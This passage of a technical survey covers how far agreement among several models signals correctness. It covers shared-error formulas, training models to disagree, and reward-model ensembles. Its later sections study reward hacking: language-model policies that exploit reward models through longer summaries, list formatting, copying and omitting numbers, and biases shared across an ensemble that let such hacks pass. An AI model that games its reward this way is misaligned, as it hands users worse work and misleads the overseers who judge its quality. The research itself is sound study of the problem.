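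In this model, each question has its own probability that a model answers it correctly. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with mean a, and they are more spread out when ρ is higher. A model that errs picks the tempting answer with probability s, and otherwise gives a wrong answer that no other model gives. For M models, with k = 1/ρ − 1,

**Floor = sᴹ × ∏ⱼ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j from 0 to M − 1**

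The product is the probability that all M models err, and sᴹ is the probability that they all pick the tempting answer if they all err. Take four models with 80% accuracy, an error correlation of 0.5 and s = 0.75. Then k = 1, and the product is 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.73 × 0.8, or 7.0%. Multiplying by 0.75⁴ gives a floor of 2.2%. If the models' errors were independent, the floor would be 0.05%.

Some questions have several tempting wrong answers, so Liu replaces sᴹ with a sum of such terms, one for each common wrong answer. Liu compared the result with the answers of four models from different companies on seven benchmarks. The table shows three of the benchmarks.

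| Benchmark | Measured floor | Predicted floor | Accuracy when all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0.4% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 3.0% | 3.0% | 76.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 14.3% | 15.5% | 70.2% |

The formula's average error across all seven was 0.9 percentage points. The largest error was on olympiad problems, where it predicted 2.2% and the measured floor was 4.0%. The formula uses the same s for every question, so it will underestimate how often models give the same wrong answer if some questions have a much more tempting wrong answer than others.

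The 3% floor has to be compared with how often the models agree. On GPQA, the figures imply that the four models agreed on only 26 of 198 questions, and graders marked six of those answers wrong. Liu found that two of the six were correct but in an unexpected format. Counting them as correct would raise accuracy when the models agree to about 85%. The other four errors came from shared conventions or assumptions. In one, every model gave an enthalpy per mole when the reference answer was per gram.

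Estimating a, ρ and s requires labels, but Liu found that a few hundred were enough. Predictions of accuracy were just as good when the pattern of wrong answers was taken from the other six benchmarks, so the pattern also carried over between subjects.

### When agreement does predict correctness

On MATH-500, Liu's four models agreed on 85% of the problems, and when they agreed, they were almost always right. Agreement on a mathematics problem is strong evidence that the answer is correct because there are many possible wrong answers, and models that err independently are unlikely to choose the same one. Wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions, which have fewer options. For programs, Liu counted two as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all the models agreed, their programs passed held-out tests 95% of the time, compared with 53% when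 the models were split.

Agreement between different models is also more useful for finding the right answer than agreement among repeated samples from one model. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a vote among four models, with one answer each, got 70% right, while a vote among 32 samples from one model got 43%. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between repeated samples and 0.47 between models from different families.

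Voting works best when the models are about equally strong. Liu acknowledges that a vote does not beat the best model when the models are very unequal. Weighting the models can help if labels are available. Nee and colleagues used labelled questions to estimate each model's reliability in each subject, and weighted the votes accordingly. Accuracy on new questions rose from 88.6% to 96.2%, slightly above the best single model's 95.3%.

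Forecasting gives a similar result. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), Douven collected probability estimates from 15 models on yes-or-no questions about future events. Combining the estimates with weights learned from 160 earlier questions gave better forecasts on 94 later ones than any single model or simple average. All 94 were decided after the models' training data ended. This matters because models that have seen the outcomes will agree and be right, which doesn't show that their agreement is reliable on new events.

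A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which checks labels for online shopping, the 21 judge configurations amounted to only 2.6 effective votes, but the panel beat every individual judge.

### Separating accuracy from shared error

Two models share fewer errors if each becomes more accurate or if their errors overlap less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these effects for models that judge whether claims are true. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and these errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

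**False agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation ρ of 0.36, this false agreement rises to 9.8%. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, but keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. They compared the models' stated answers with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. After adjusting for how often each said "true", false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for one kind of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from accuracy. The part of false agreement due to accuracy fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the rest fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. When two probes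 judged the same claims, they disagreed on only about 40% of the claims that the better probe got wrong.

Some shared errors can be proved without labels. Each false claim has an opposite that must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, even if we don't know which claim is false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in ten of 100 such pairs, and in six of those ten they also accept the true one. The six contradictions prove that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%, but without labels, the other four can't be distinguished from correct agreement.

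The same answers cannot prove a higher minimum without further assumptions. On three of the datasets, 8–37% of what two models' answers jointly accepted was false, but contradictions proved only 2–11% to be false. Models that consistently apply the same wrong rule would produce no contradictions.

Gorbett and colleagues then trained a detector on both models' activations to find false claims among those both probes accepted. Its average AUROC was 0.82 on the datasets it was trained on, but only 0.64–0.66 on new ones. On familiar datasets, probes trained to recognise true claims reached 0.90, so more accurate probes found more shared errors than a detector trained to find them.

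### What mixing providers or families buys

Models from different families usually have less correlated errors, but the difference is often small.

| Models compared | Error correlation, same family or provider | Different |
|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE, 21 judge configurations | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, 15 models, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, 15 models, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Liu, average of five benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.47 |
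| Gorbett and colleagues, probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading judges | 0.40 | 0.42 |

With Liu's correlations, four models from one family are equivalent to 1.6 independent votes, and four from different families to 1.7. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered false agreement from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe but raised it from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. In the legal benchmark, models that gave similar answers tended to be similarly capable rather than from the same company.

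Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much more, but the mixed panel can be less accurate than a few strong models alone. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the majority vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. Three of the leading judges alone reached 93.3%.

A developer should choose accurate models first, then measure how often they share errors before adding another model for variety. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs of models, so testing a particular pair on a labelled sample is a much better guide to how often they falsely agree than checking whether they come from different companies.

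## Training models to expose a shared wrong rule

Labels can reveal an error that every model makes, but first someone has to find the inputs worth labelling. One way is to train several models on the same labelled data with an added penalty for similarity. If another rule also fits the data, one of the models may learn it, and that model will disagree with the others wherever the two rules give different answers.

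### DivDis

The DivDis method, which Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head learns the training labels. A penalty also pushes the heads' predictions on unlabelled OOD data towards statistical independence. Training minimises

**Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))**

CE is the cross-entropy loss of head fᵢ on the training labels. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The last term keeps the share of inputs each head assigns to each class close to an expected share p(y), so that no head gives every new input the same answer. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

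Suppose the labelled images are red circles and blue squares, and the unlabelled images show all four combinations equally often. Two heads that both use colour always agree, so the mutual information between their answers is 1 bit. If one head uses colour and the other uses shape, each pair of answers occurs on a quarter of the unlabelled images and the mutual information is zero. A head that reversed the colour head's answer on every unlabelled image would disagree with it more often than the shape head does, but it would still be using colour, and the mutual information would be 1 bit. DivDis therefore penalises a reversed head as much as a copy.

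### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train separate models in sequence. In their method, D-BAT, the first model gets ordinary training. The second learns the same labels but also minimises its agreement with the first on unlabelled OOD inputs. For two classes, A and B, its loss is

**CE(h₂) + α · average of −log(p₁(A)p₂(B) + p₁(B)p₂(A))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' predicted probabilities, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn at random from the two predictions differ. If both models give class A 90%, this probability is 18% and the penalty is 1.7. If the second model gives class A only 10%, the probability is 82% and the penalty is 0.2. With more than two classes, D-BAT compares one model's predicted class with all the others combined.

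The second model is trained toward nearly the same goals as the critic in an error bound, but here it is a candidate for deployment. Pagliardini and colleagues advise against training the models simultaneously, because this was less stable and could miss the simplest rule, which may be the correct one. They also analysed a simple case where two features each predict the label perfectly and the first model uses one of them. They proved that D-BAT then finds the other feature if the unlabelled data contain inputs on which the two conflict.

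### Penalising similar gradients

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, compare what the models respond to instead of what they predict. The gradient of a model's top score with respect to its input shows how the score responds to a small change in each input feature. Their loss adds up the dot products of these gradients over all pairs of models and all training examples:

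**Σᵢ CE(gᵢ) + λ Σ ∇gᵢ(h) · ∇gⱼ(h)**

Here h is the input to the classifiers gᵢ and gⱼ, either the image itself or features from a shared network. If the input were two numbers, one for colour and one for shape, a model that uses colour might have the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses shape (0, 1). The dot product of these gradients is 0, while for two colour models it is 1. This method needs no unlabelled data during training.

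Two models can also have perpendicular gradients and still give the same answer on every real image. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photo contains 3,072 numbers, and most ways of changing them produce nothing that looks like a photo. The models could differ only in how they respond to such changes. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, therefore penalise the distance between each gradient and its projection onto the directions in which natural images vary. They also replace the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between gradients, which a model can't reduce just by shrinking its gradient. Learning the natural directions requires unlabelled images, ideally of the kind expected in use.

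### Results with a perfect shortcut

The hardest tests use training data in which the shortcut predicts every label. In Waterbirds, for example, each picture shows a water bird or a land bird against a background of water or land. Lee and colleagues removed every training picture in which the bird and background did not match. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained model and of the better of two models trained to differ. The DivDis figures are for the worst-performing combination of label and shortcut, and the D-BAT figures are for the whole test set.

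| Method | Correct feature | Shortcut | Ordinary training | Trained to differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Bird | Background | 7.0% | 82.4% |
| DivDis | Open mouth | Lipstick | 57.0% | 85.6% |
| DivDis | Meaning of a sentence pair | Negation words | 22.8% | 71.5% |
| D-BAT | Shape of a digit | Colour | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| D-BAT | Item of clothing | Adjoining digit | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| D-BAT | Car or truck | Adjoining digit | 50.0% | 73.3% |

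These results depend on using labelled data to choose the better model. Lee and colleagues used 16 labelled OOD examples, and Pagliardini and colleagues used a labelled validation set in which the shortcut was random. But labels alone were not enough. On Waterbirds, using them to pick the better member of an ordinary two-model ensemble gave only 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds well enough.

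The gains can be much smaller when the shortcut occurs naturally. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a drain that doctors have already inserted as treatment, which a model can use as a shortcut. DivDis raised the AUC for patients without a drain from 0.717 to 0.737. For this test, Lee and colleagues balanced the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain, which requires knowing about the shortcut in advance. On Camelyon17's tumour images, D-BAT raised accuracy at a new hospital from 80.3% to 93.1% using unlabelled images from that hospital, and to 88.8% using unlabelled images from another hospital.

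Teney and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on collages of four small images: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photo. Each of the four predicted the label in training. Each column below shows the best model's accuracy when only that column's image predicts the label.

| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 with different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
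| 8 with gradient penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 96 with gradient penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| DivDis, 2 heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Trained on that part alone | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All 32 ordinary models used the digit. The gradient penalty found all four features, but it needed many models to do so well, and it worked poorly on larger inputs. When Lee and colleagues doubled the height and width of the collages, 16 models trained with the penalty scored at about chance on every feature except the digit, while four DivDis heads still reached 73% on house numbers.

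### Generating the missing images

Suitable unlabelled data may not exist. Scimeca and colleagues tried to generate them with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set. They trained the model on images in which all the features were perfectly correlated. Partway through training, it produced new combinations of features as well as familiar ones, such as a shape in a colour never paired with it in the training data. These new images are counterfactuals, because they show what an input would look like if one feature changed and another did not. Earlier in training, the model's output didn't resemble the data, and later it reproduced the familiar combinations almost exactly.

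The researchers then trained sets of 100 networks to disagree on 3,000 generated images, using five different penalties. Without a penalty, every network relied on the shortcut. The table gives the range across the five penalties.

| Dataset and shortcut | Left the shortcut, real OOD images | Left the shortcut, generated images | ID accuracy, no penalty | ID accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
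| Coloured shapes, colour | 1–16% | 4–11% | 100% | 76–92% |
| UTKFace, ethnicity | 6–38% | 2–23% | 92% | 76–84% |
| CelebA, pale skin | 0–14% | 0–9% | 86% | 65–86% |

The two sources of images gave similar results for the coloured shapes, but real images moved more networks off the shortcut in both sets of faces, although Scimeca and colleagues describe the sources as comparable. The lower ID accuracy is a bigger problem, because some of the new disagreement may come from networks that are just worse. On CelebA, the one penalty that left accuracy unchanged moved no network off the shortcut. The method also depends on stopping the diffusion model at the right time. For the coloured shapes, the researchers could count new combinations with a classifier trained on every combination, but a developer with only correlated data could not train such a classifier.

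Altering existing images is simpler. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a network whose heads learn to label clean satellite images correctly and to disagree on blurred ones. Each training image has a 30% chance of being blurred. This may help flag degraded images, but a blurred red circle is still red and round, so blurring would not separate colour from shape.

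### What the unlabelled data must contain

Lee and colleagues and Pagliardini and colleagues criticise each other's penalties. Lee and colleagues point out that two models can disagree on every input and still use the same feature. Pagliardini and colleagues reply that two models with opposite answers have maximum mutual information even if they use different features, so DivDis can reject the pair it should find. Which objection matters depends on how often the features conflict in the unlabelled data. The table shows this for a colour model and a shape model when the two classes are equally common.

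| Unlabelled images on which colour and shape match | Disagreement | Mutual information | Penalty that favours this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit | D-BAT |
| 25% | 75% | 0.19 bits | Neither fully |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | DivDis |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit | Neither |

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed this pattern with pictures that joined a digit to a photo. D-BAT worked best when the two always conflicted, and DivDis worked best when they matched half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points when the mix differed from the best one, and adjusting the penalty's strength or adding models did not recover the loss. If the features always match, as in the last row, no method that relies on these predictions can separate them. A developer who doesn't know the shortcut can't measure the mix, so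 running both methods is safer than choosing one.

### Disagreement from meaningless rules

The new data may also differ from the training data in some obvious but irrelevant way, such as the colour of a hospital's tissue stain. A model, like a critic, can then reverse its answer on the new images. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when this is easier than learning another useful feature. A weaker penalty reduces the risk, and their experiments used penalty weights (α) from 1 down to one millionth. For Camelyon17, they chose α using labelled images from a hospital outside the training set, so the procedure did use OOD labels.

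Diversity alone can't guarantee that any of the models is useful. Suppose the correct label for each of two unlabelled images is A. The other possible labellings of the pair are AB, BA and BB. Three models that gave these answers would be highly diverse, since no two would agree on more than one image, but none would be right on more than half the images. Benoit and colleagues proved that on n inputs, 2n − 1 models can be this diverse without any of them exceeding 50% accuracy.

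The methods work in practice because networks are still more likely to learn some rules than others. Pagliardini and colleagues describe D-BAT as searching among the few simplest rules that fit the data, instead of accepting only the simplest. If the correct rule is much more complicated than several wrong ones, the search may stop before reaching it.

Marchant and colleagues add that D-BAT's loss has no formal guarantee of consistency, but even a consistent loss would not make the resulting rules meaningful.

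### Pretrained features and the number of models

Which rules a network can find also depends on its architecture and pretraining. In Benoit and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds and on pictures of household objects, the best choice of architecture and pretraining beat the second best by 10 to 20 points. No choice was best on both datasets, and accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict which would do best.

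Which network works best also depends on the unlabelled data. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, D-BAT reached 89% accuracy with a fully connected network and 57% with a ResNet18. With the same training data but different unlabelled images, the fully connected network reached 55% and the ResNet18 reached 77%. The two networks had learned different shortcuts at first, and each did well only when the unlabelled images contradicted its own shortcut.

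Like critics, models trained on a fixed network's features can't use information that those features lack. Pagliardini and colleagues make this objection to the gradient method, which often trains small classifiers on such features. If models trained to disagree still agree, the training data may allow only one rule, or the features may lack the information needed for another. Repeating the search with a differently pretrained network can help distinguish these cases.

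Nobody knows in advance how many rules to look for. Two DivDis heads were too few for the four-part collages. But on Waterbirds, increasing the number of models from two to five left D-BAT at 57.1% with one pretrained network and DivDis between 48% and 52% with another. DivDis got worse with 64 heads. Teney and colleagues warn that too few models may mix the correct feature with a shortcut, while too many may split the correct rule into parts. A developer can add models until the new ones lose ID accuracy or stop using new features.

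### Choosing which inputs to label

DivDis ranks unlabelled inputs by how much the heads' predictions differ, then gets labels for the top few. If one head uses colour and the other shape, and each applies its rule without error, the label of a single blue circle shows which head is right. One label was also enough in Lee and colleagues' experiment with joined digits and photos. On Waterbirds and faces with perfect shortcuts, DivDis with four labelled OOD images beat two methods that added 128 such images to ordinary training, though those methods did not use the unlabelled data.

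Random labels also work, but less efficiently. Lee and colleagues proved that they identify the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ if their number is

**m = 2(ln 2N − ln δ) / Δ²**

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 50 points and δ = 5%, this gives about 35 labels. The formula is cautious. If two perfect rules differ on half the images, five random labels will include at least one disputed image 97% of the time. With a difference of only ten points, the formula gives almost 900. Random labels have another advantage, because they also estimate the chosen head's overall accuracy. Labels for disputed inputs show only which head is better on those inputs.

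Ordinary active learning requests labels for the inputs a model is unsure about, so it can miss informative ones. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that a shortcut can make a model confidently wrong, so active learning never requests the labels that would correct it. The paper's method averages uncertainty over all the inputs from one source, such as a camera or region, and requests labels from the most uncertain sources. This improved accuracy on the worst-performing groups. But it relies on the shortcut's exceptions being somewhat more uncertain on average, and a model that ignores shape completely is as confident about a blue circle as about a blue square. A second model that uses shape would still expose the conflict.

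Sometimes a person can choose between the models without new labels. Lee and colleagues used heat maps to show which part of an image each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other the photo, so anyone who knew the task was to recognise vehicles could pick the right one.

### Finding out that the data left the rule open

If several models are equally accurate on held-out ID data but disagree on new inputs for meaningful reasons, the training data underspecify the task. The developer can collect examples that distinguish between the models or specify which feature they should use. Because the training penalty creates this disagreement, its rate does not estimate error. For example, two independent DivDis heads with balanced classes disagree on half of the new inputs, regardless of which head is right.

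Adapting a network to new data can also fail to determine which rule it learns. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted an image network to blurred photos by making its predictions more confident, and repeated this five times with different seeds. All five runs ended with nearly the same average entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from 33% to 45%. They then adapted several copies together, penalized the copies for being similar, and averaged their predictions. When photos arrived one at a time, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points. With a vision transformer, averaging several copies without the penalties already raised accuracy by 2.2 points, so most of that gain may not have come from making the copies differ.

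For language models that write code, the ambiguity may be in the instructions. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on short programming tasks whose descriptions were missing details. Programs sampled from the same model differed in behaviour 2.8 times as often as with the full descriptions. Yet on 50% to 73% of the incomplete tasks in one benchmark, all ten sampled programs behaved the same way, so a user could not tell from their agreement that the task had more than one reading.

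## Reward models and agents, where optimisation itself causes the shift

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the training itself causes the distribution shift. A reward model scores responses to a prompt. Developers fit it to pairs of responses in which people chose the better one, then train the language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. As the policy changes, its responses become less like the ones people compared, so the reward model scores inputs increasingly far from its training data.

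Training a policy favours responses that the reward model overrates, because they score highly, whereas a hospital's new scanner doesn't favour images that a model gets wrong. If training goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the actual quality falls, which is known as reward hacking or overoptimisation. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models can expose a response that only some members overrate. But the policy can then move towards responses that all of them overrate, which disagreement will not reveal.

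There are two common ways to optimise against a reward model. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights, usually with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The KL divergence between the two models' responses measures how far the policy has moved.

### Combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁ to Rₖ of k reward models:

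**Mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σᵢ Rᵢ**

**Minimum: minᵢ Rᵢ**

**Mean minus variance: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)²**

The weight λ sets how heavily disagreement counts against a response. The table applies the three rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 9, 9, 1 | 7.4 | 1 | 2.3 |
| B | 7, 7, 7, 7, 4 | 6.4 | 4 | 5.7 |
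| C | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

The mean ranks A first, then B, then C. The minimum reverses that order, and the third rule ranks B first. The mean rewards a bad response if the four high scores for A are mistakes, and the other two rules reject a good one if the single low score is the mistake. All three rules would prefer a response that every model scored 8, whether or not it deserved that score.

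The scores must also share a zero point. Comparisons between two responses to the same prompt determine only the difference between their scores, so one reward model could add 10 to every score for that prompt and fit the data equally well. The minimum would then almost never come from that model, and the variance would be high even if the models agreed on the differences between responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small penalty during training on the squared sum of each pair's two scores.

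### Equal reward models that diverge

Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether reward models that are equally accurate on in-distribution data still agree under optimisation. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article.

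At 3 billion parameters, the largest of the three sizes, average accuracy on held-out ID data was 71.4% for Reddit summaries, 69.2% for the assistant and 91.3% for factual consistency. The standard deviation among the 25 models was at most 0.8 points.

The models diverged once the researchers used them to choose responses. In best-of-n sampling, the model that chose the response gave it the highest score. Models from the same pretraining run scored it somewhat lower, and models from other pretraining runs scored it much lower. Using larger reward models did not close this gap. For both Reddit summaries and assistant responses, two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses from the same 16 more than half the time.

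As reinforcement learning on the Reddit task went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries became less correlated. The correlation fell most when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weak, and it was lower between reward models with different pretraining. Disagreement therefore detects some of the shift that optimisation causes, provided the ensemble includes models from more than one pretraining run.

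### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues then optimised against ensembles of five reward models, whose members came either from different pretraining runs (a pretraining ensemble) or from the same one (a fine-tuning ensemble). A larger T5 reward model judged the results. On the Reddit task, they used best-of-n sampling and averaged the scores of each ensemble's members. The larger model rated the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy in 85.3% of cases for a single reward model, 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for a pretraining ensemble.

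This judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. The researchers also used PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on those data. Its judgements also favoured ensembles over single reward models, on both Reddit summaries and assistant responses. With best-of-n sampling, the advantage of pretraining ensembles over fine-tuning ones was statistically significant only for the summaries.

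During reinforcement learning, the score from the larger T5 judge sometimes fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models, and in many cases with fine-tuning ensembles. With pretraining ensembles, it happened only at the smallest model size. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking than the T5 judge, which suggests the T5 judge shared some of the ensembles' errors.

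The method of combining the scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

### Hacks that survived the ensemble

Even pretraining ensembles rewarded some responses for the wrong reasons. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for large changes in the policies' outputs and found five that the ensembles had not prevented:

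- The assistant wrote about half of its responses as lists. Only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had this format, and it was equally common among preferred and rejected ones.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The amount of text they copied from the original post, measured by the longest sequence of characters in common, also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became much shorter.
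- These summaries also left out numbers, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The members of the ensemble all scored these changes as improvements. People had slightly preferred longer Reddit summaries and more copying, and training turned these slight preferences into extreme ones. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

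Disagreement would have been a poor way to detect these hacks, but simpler measurements exposed them. Comparing the length and format of new outputs with those of the preference data requires no labels. This comparison shows only that something has changed, so a person still has to read some of the outputs to decide whether they are better.

### Why Coste and colleagues found larger benefits

Coste and colleagues used the setup of earlier work by Gao and others, in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of people, both to label the training comparisons and to measure the final quality. They fine-tuned five smaller reward models from the same pretrained model, using different seeds. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters.

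With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score over single reward models by up to about 30% without label noise and 75% with it. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy. Under reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to do the same, which noticeably lowered the final score.

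| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training labels | Gold reward model | People |
| What differs between members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining or fine-tuning seed |
| Judge of final quality | The same gold model | Larger reward model and PaLM 2 |
| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |

Weaker optimisation can't explain why Coste and colleagues got better best-of-n results, because they optimised much harder. Best-of-n sampling produces a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 8.4 for their n = 12,500 and 3.2 for n = 64.

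The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. If the gold model overrates long answers, a policy that writes long answers gets a high gold score, which the experiment counts as an improvement. The experiment therefore misses reward hacks that also raise the gold score. Randomly reversed labels also don't favour any particular feature, whereas human raters may consistently favour length or a confident tone. The larger benefits are good evidence that ensembles reduce errors that vary between members, but they provide little evidence about biases in human preferences that every member learns.

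*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a similar gold-model setup to test an ensemble that needs less compute, a single reward model with three output heads. This ensemble reached about the same gold score as three separate reward models, and both avoided much of the overoptimisation seen with a single-head reward model. However, the heads share almost all of the network, and this test also can't reveal biases they share with the gold model.

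### What a very large ensemble converges to

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved what happens as the number of reward models grows. Their starting point is a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. If π₀ is the starting policy, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty, the best policy gives response y to prompt x with probability

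**π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)**

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Let r* be the true reward, Rₙ the mean of n reward models drawn independently from the same training process, and r̄ the average reward model that this process produces. If all the rewards are bounded, then as n grows,

**expected r* under π(Rₙ) → expected r* under π(r̄)**

Here π(Rₙ) and π(r̄) are the best policies for those two rewards. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If r̄ equals r*, the errors average out and a large ensemble is as good as the true reward. If the reward models share a bias b, so that r̄ = r* + b, the ensemble leads to the best policy for the biased reward. Adding more models of the same kind cannot remove b.

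The formula also shows how optimisation magnifies the bias. Suppose two responses are equally good and the starting policy gives them equal probability, but every reward model overrates the first by 1 point. The trained policy makes the first response exp(1/β) times as likely as the second. With β = 0.5, the first is about 7 times as likely, so the policy chooses it in 88% of the cases where it gives either response. With β = 0.1, the first is about 22,000 times as likely. A bias that is the same for every response to a prompt has no effect, because Z(x) cancels it out.

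The theorem applies to policies that optimise the reward perfectly. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n sampling came close to this optimum, but three common training algorithms fell well short of it. The researchers did not test ensembles.

A stronger KL penalty limits the damage in this formula, but keeping the policy close to its starting point doesn't rule out reward hacking. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) studies methods that train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. It constructs a case where the data cover a good response well but contain very few comparisons involving a bad one. If people happen to prefer the bad response in one of those comparisons, several standard methods make that response much too likely, even though the policy stays close to the starting model. Reward models trained on the same comparisons would all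 learn from the same misleading label, so an ensemble might not help.

### Disagreement measures only the errors that differ

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separate each reward model's error into a part c that all J models share and a part u that is independent for each model. With the models' scores on a common scale,

**Variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J**

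**Expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)**

Disagreement here means the variance of the models' scores for one response, which the shared part c does not affect. Suppose one set of five models has Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.25, and another has Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 4. The second set disagrees 16 times as much (3.2 against 0.2), but its mean score is more accurate, with an error variance of 0.8 against 1.05.

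As with classifiers on unlabelled data, inferring c from the scores alone requires a further assumption. Measuring it requires outside evidence, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer.

The shared error matters more as the number of candidate responses grows. If the error in the mean score is normally distributed around zero with variance v, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, where K is the number of candidates. For the first set of models, this limit is 2.4 points with 16 candidates and 3.4 with 256.

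Afrin and Shihab also tested several ways of combining five evaluators on school mathematics problems. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and the evaluators chose one. Of the 120 test problems, 44 had a correct answer among the 32. The mean score picked out a correct answer for 12 problems, and penalising disagreement raised this only to 13, the same as using the minimum score. The best single evaluator did so for 9. Using all five evaluators was 2.8 percentage points more accurate than the average single evaluator, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

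Disagreement may also be a poor guide to which responses people should label. Afrin and Shihab cite work by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. That explanation fits Eisenstein and colleagues' later results.

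### Training against several evaluators

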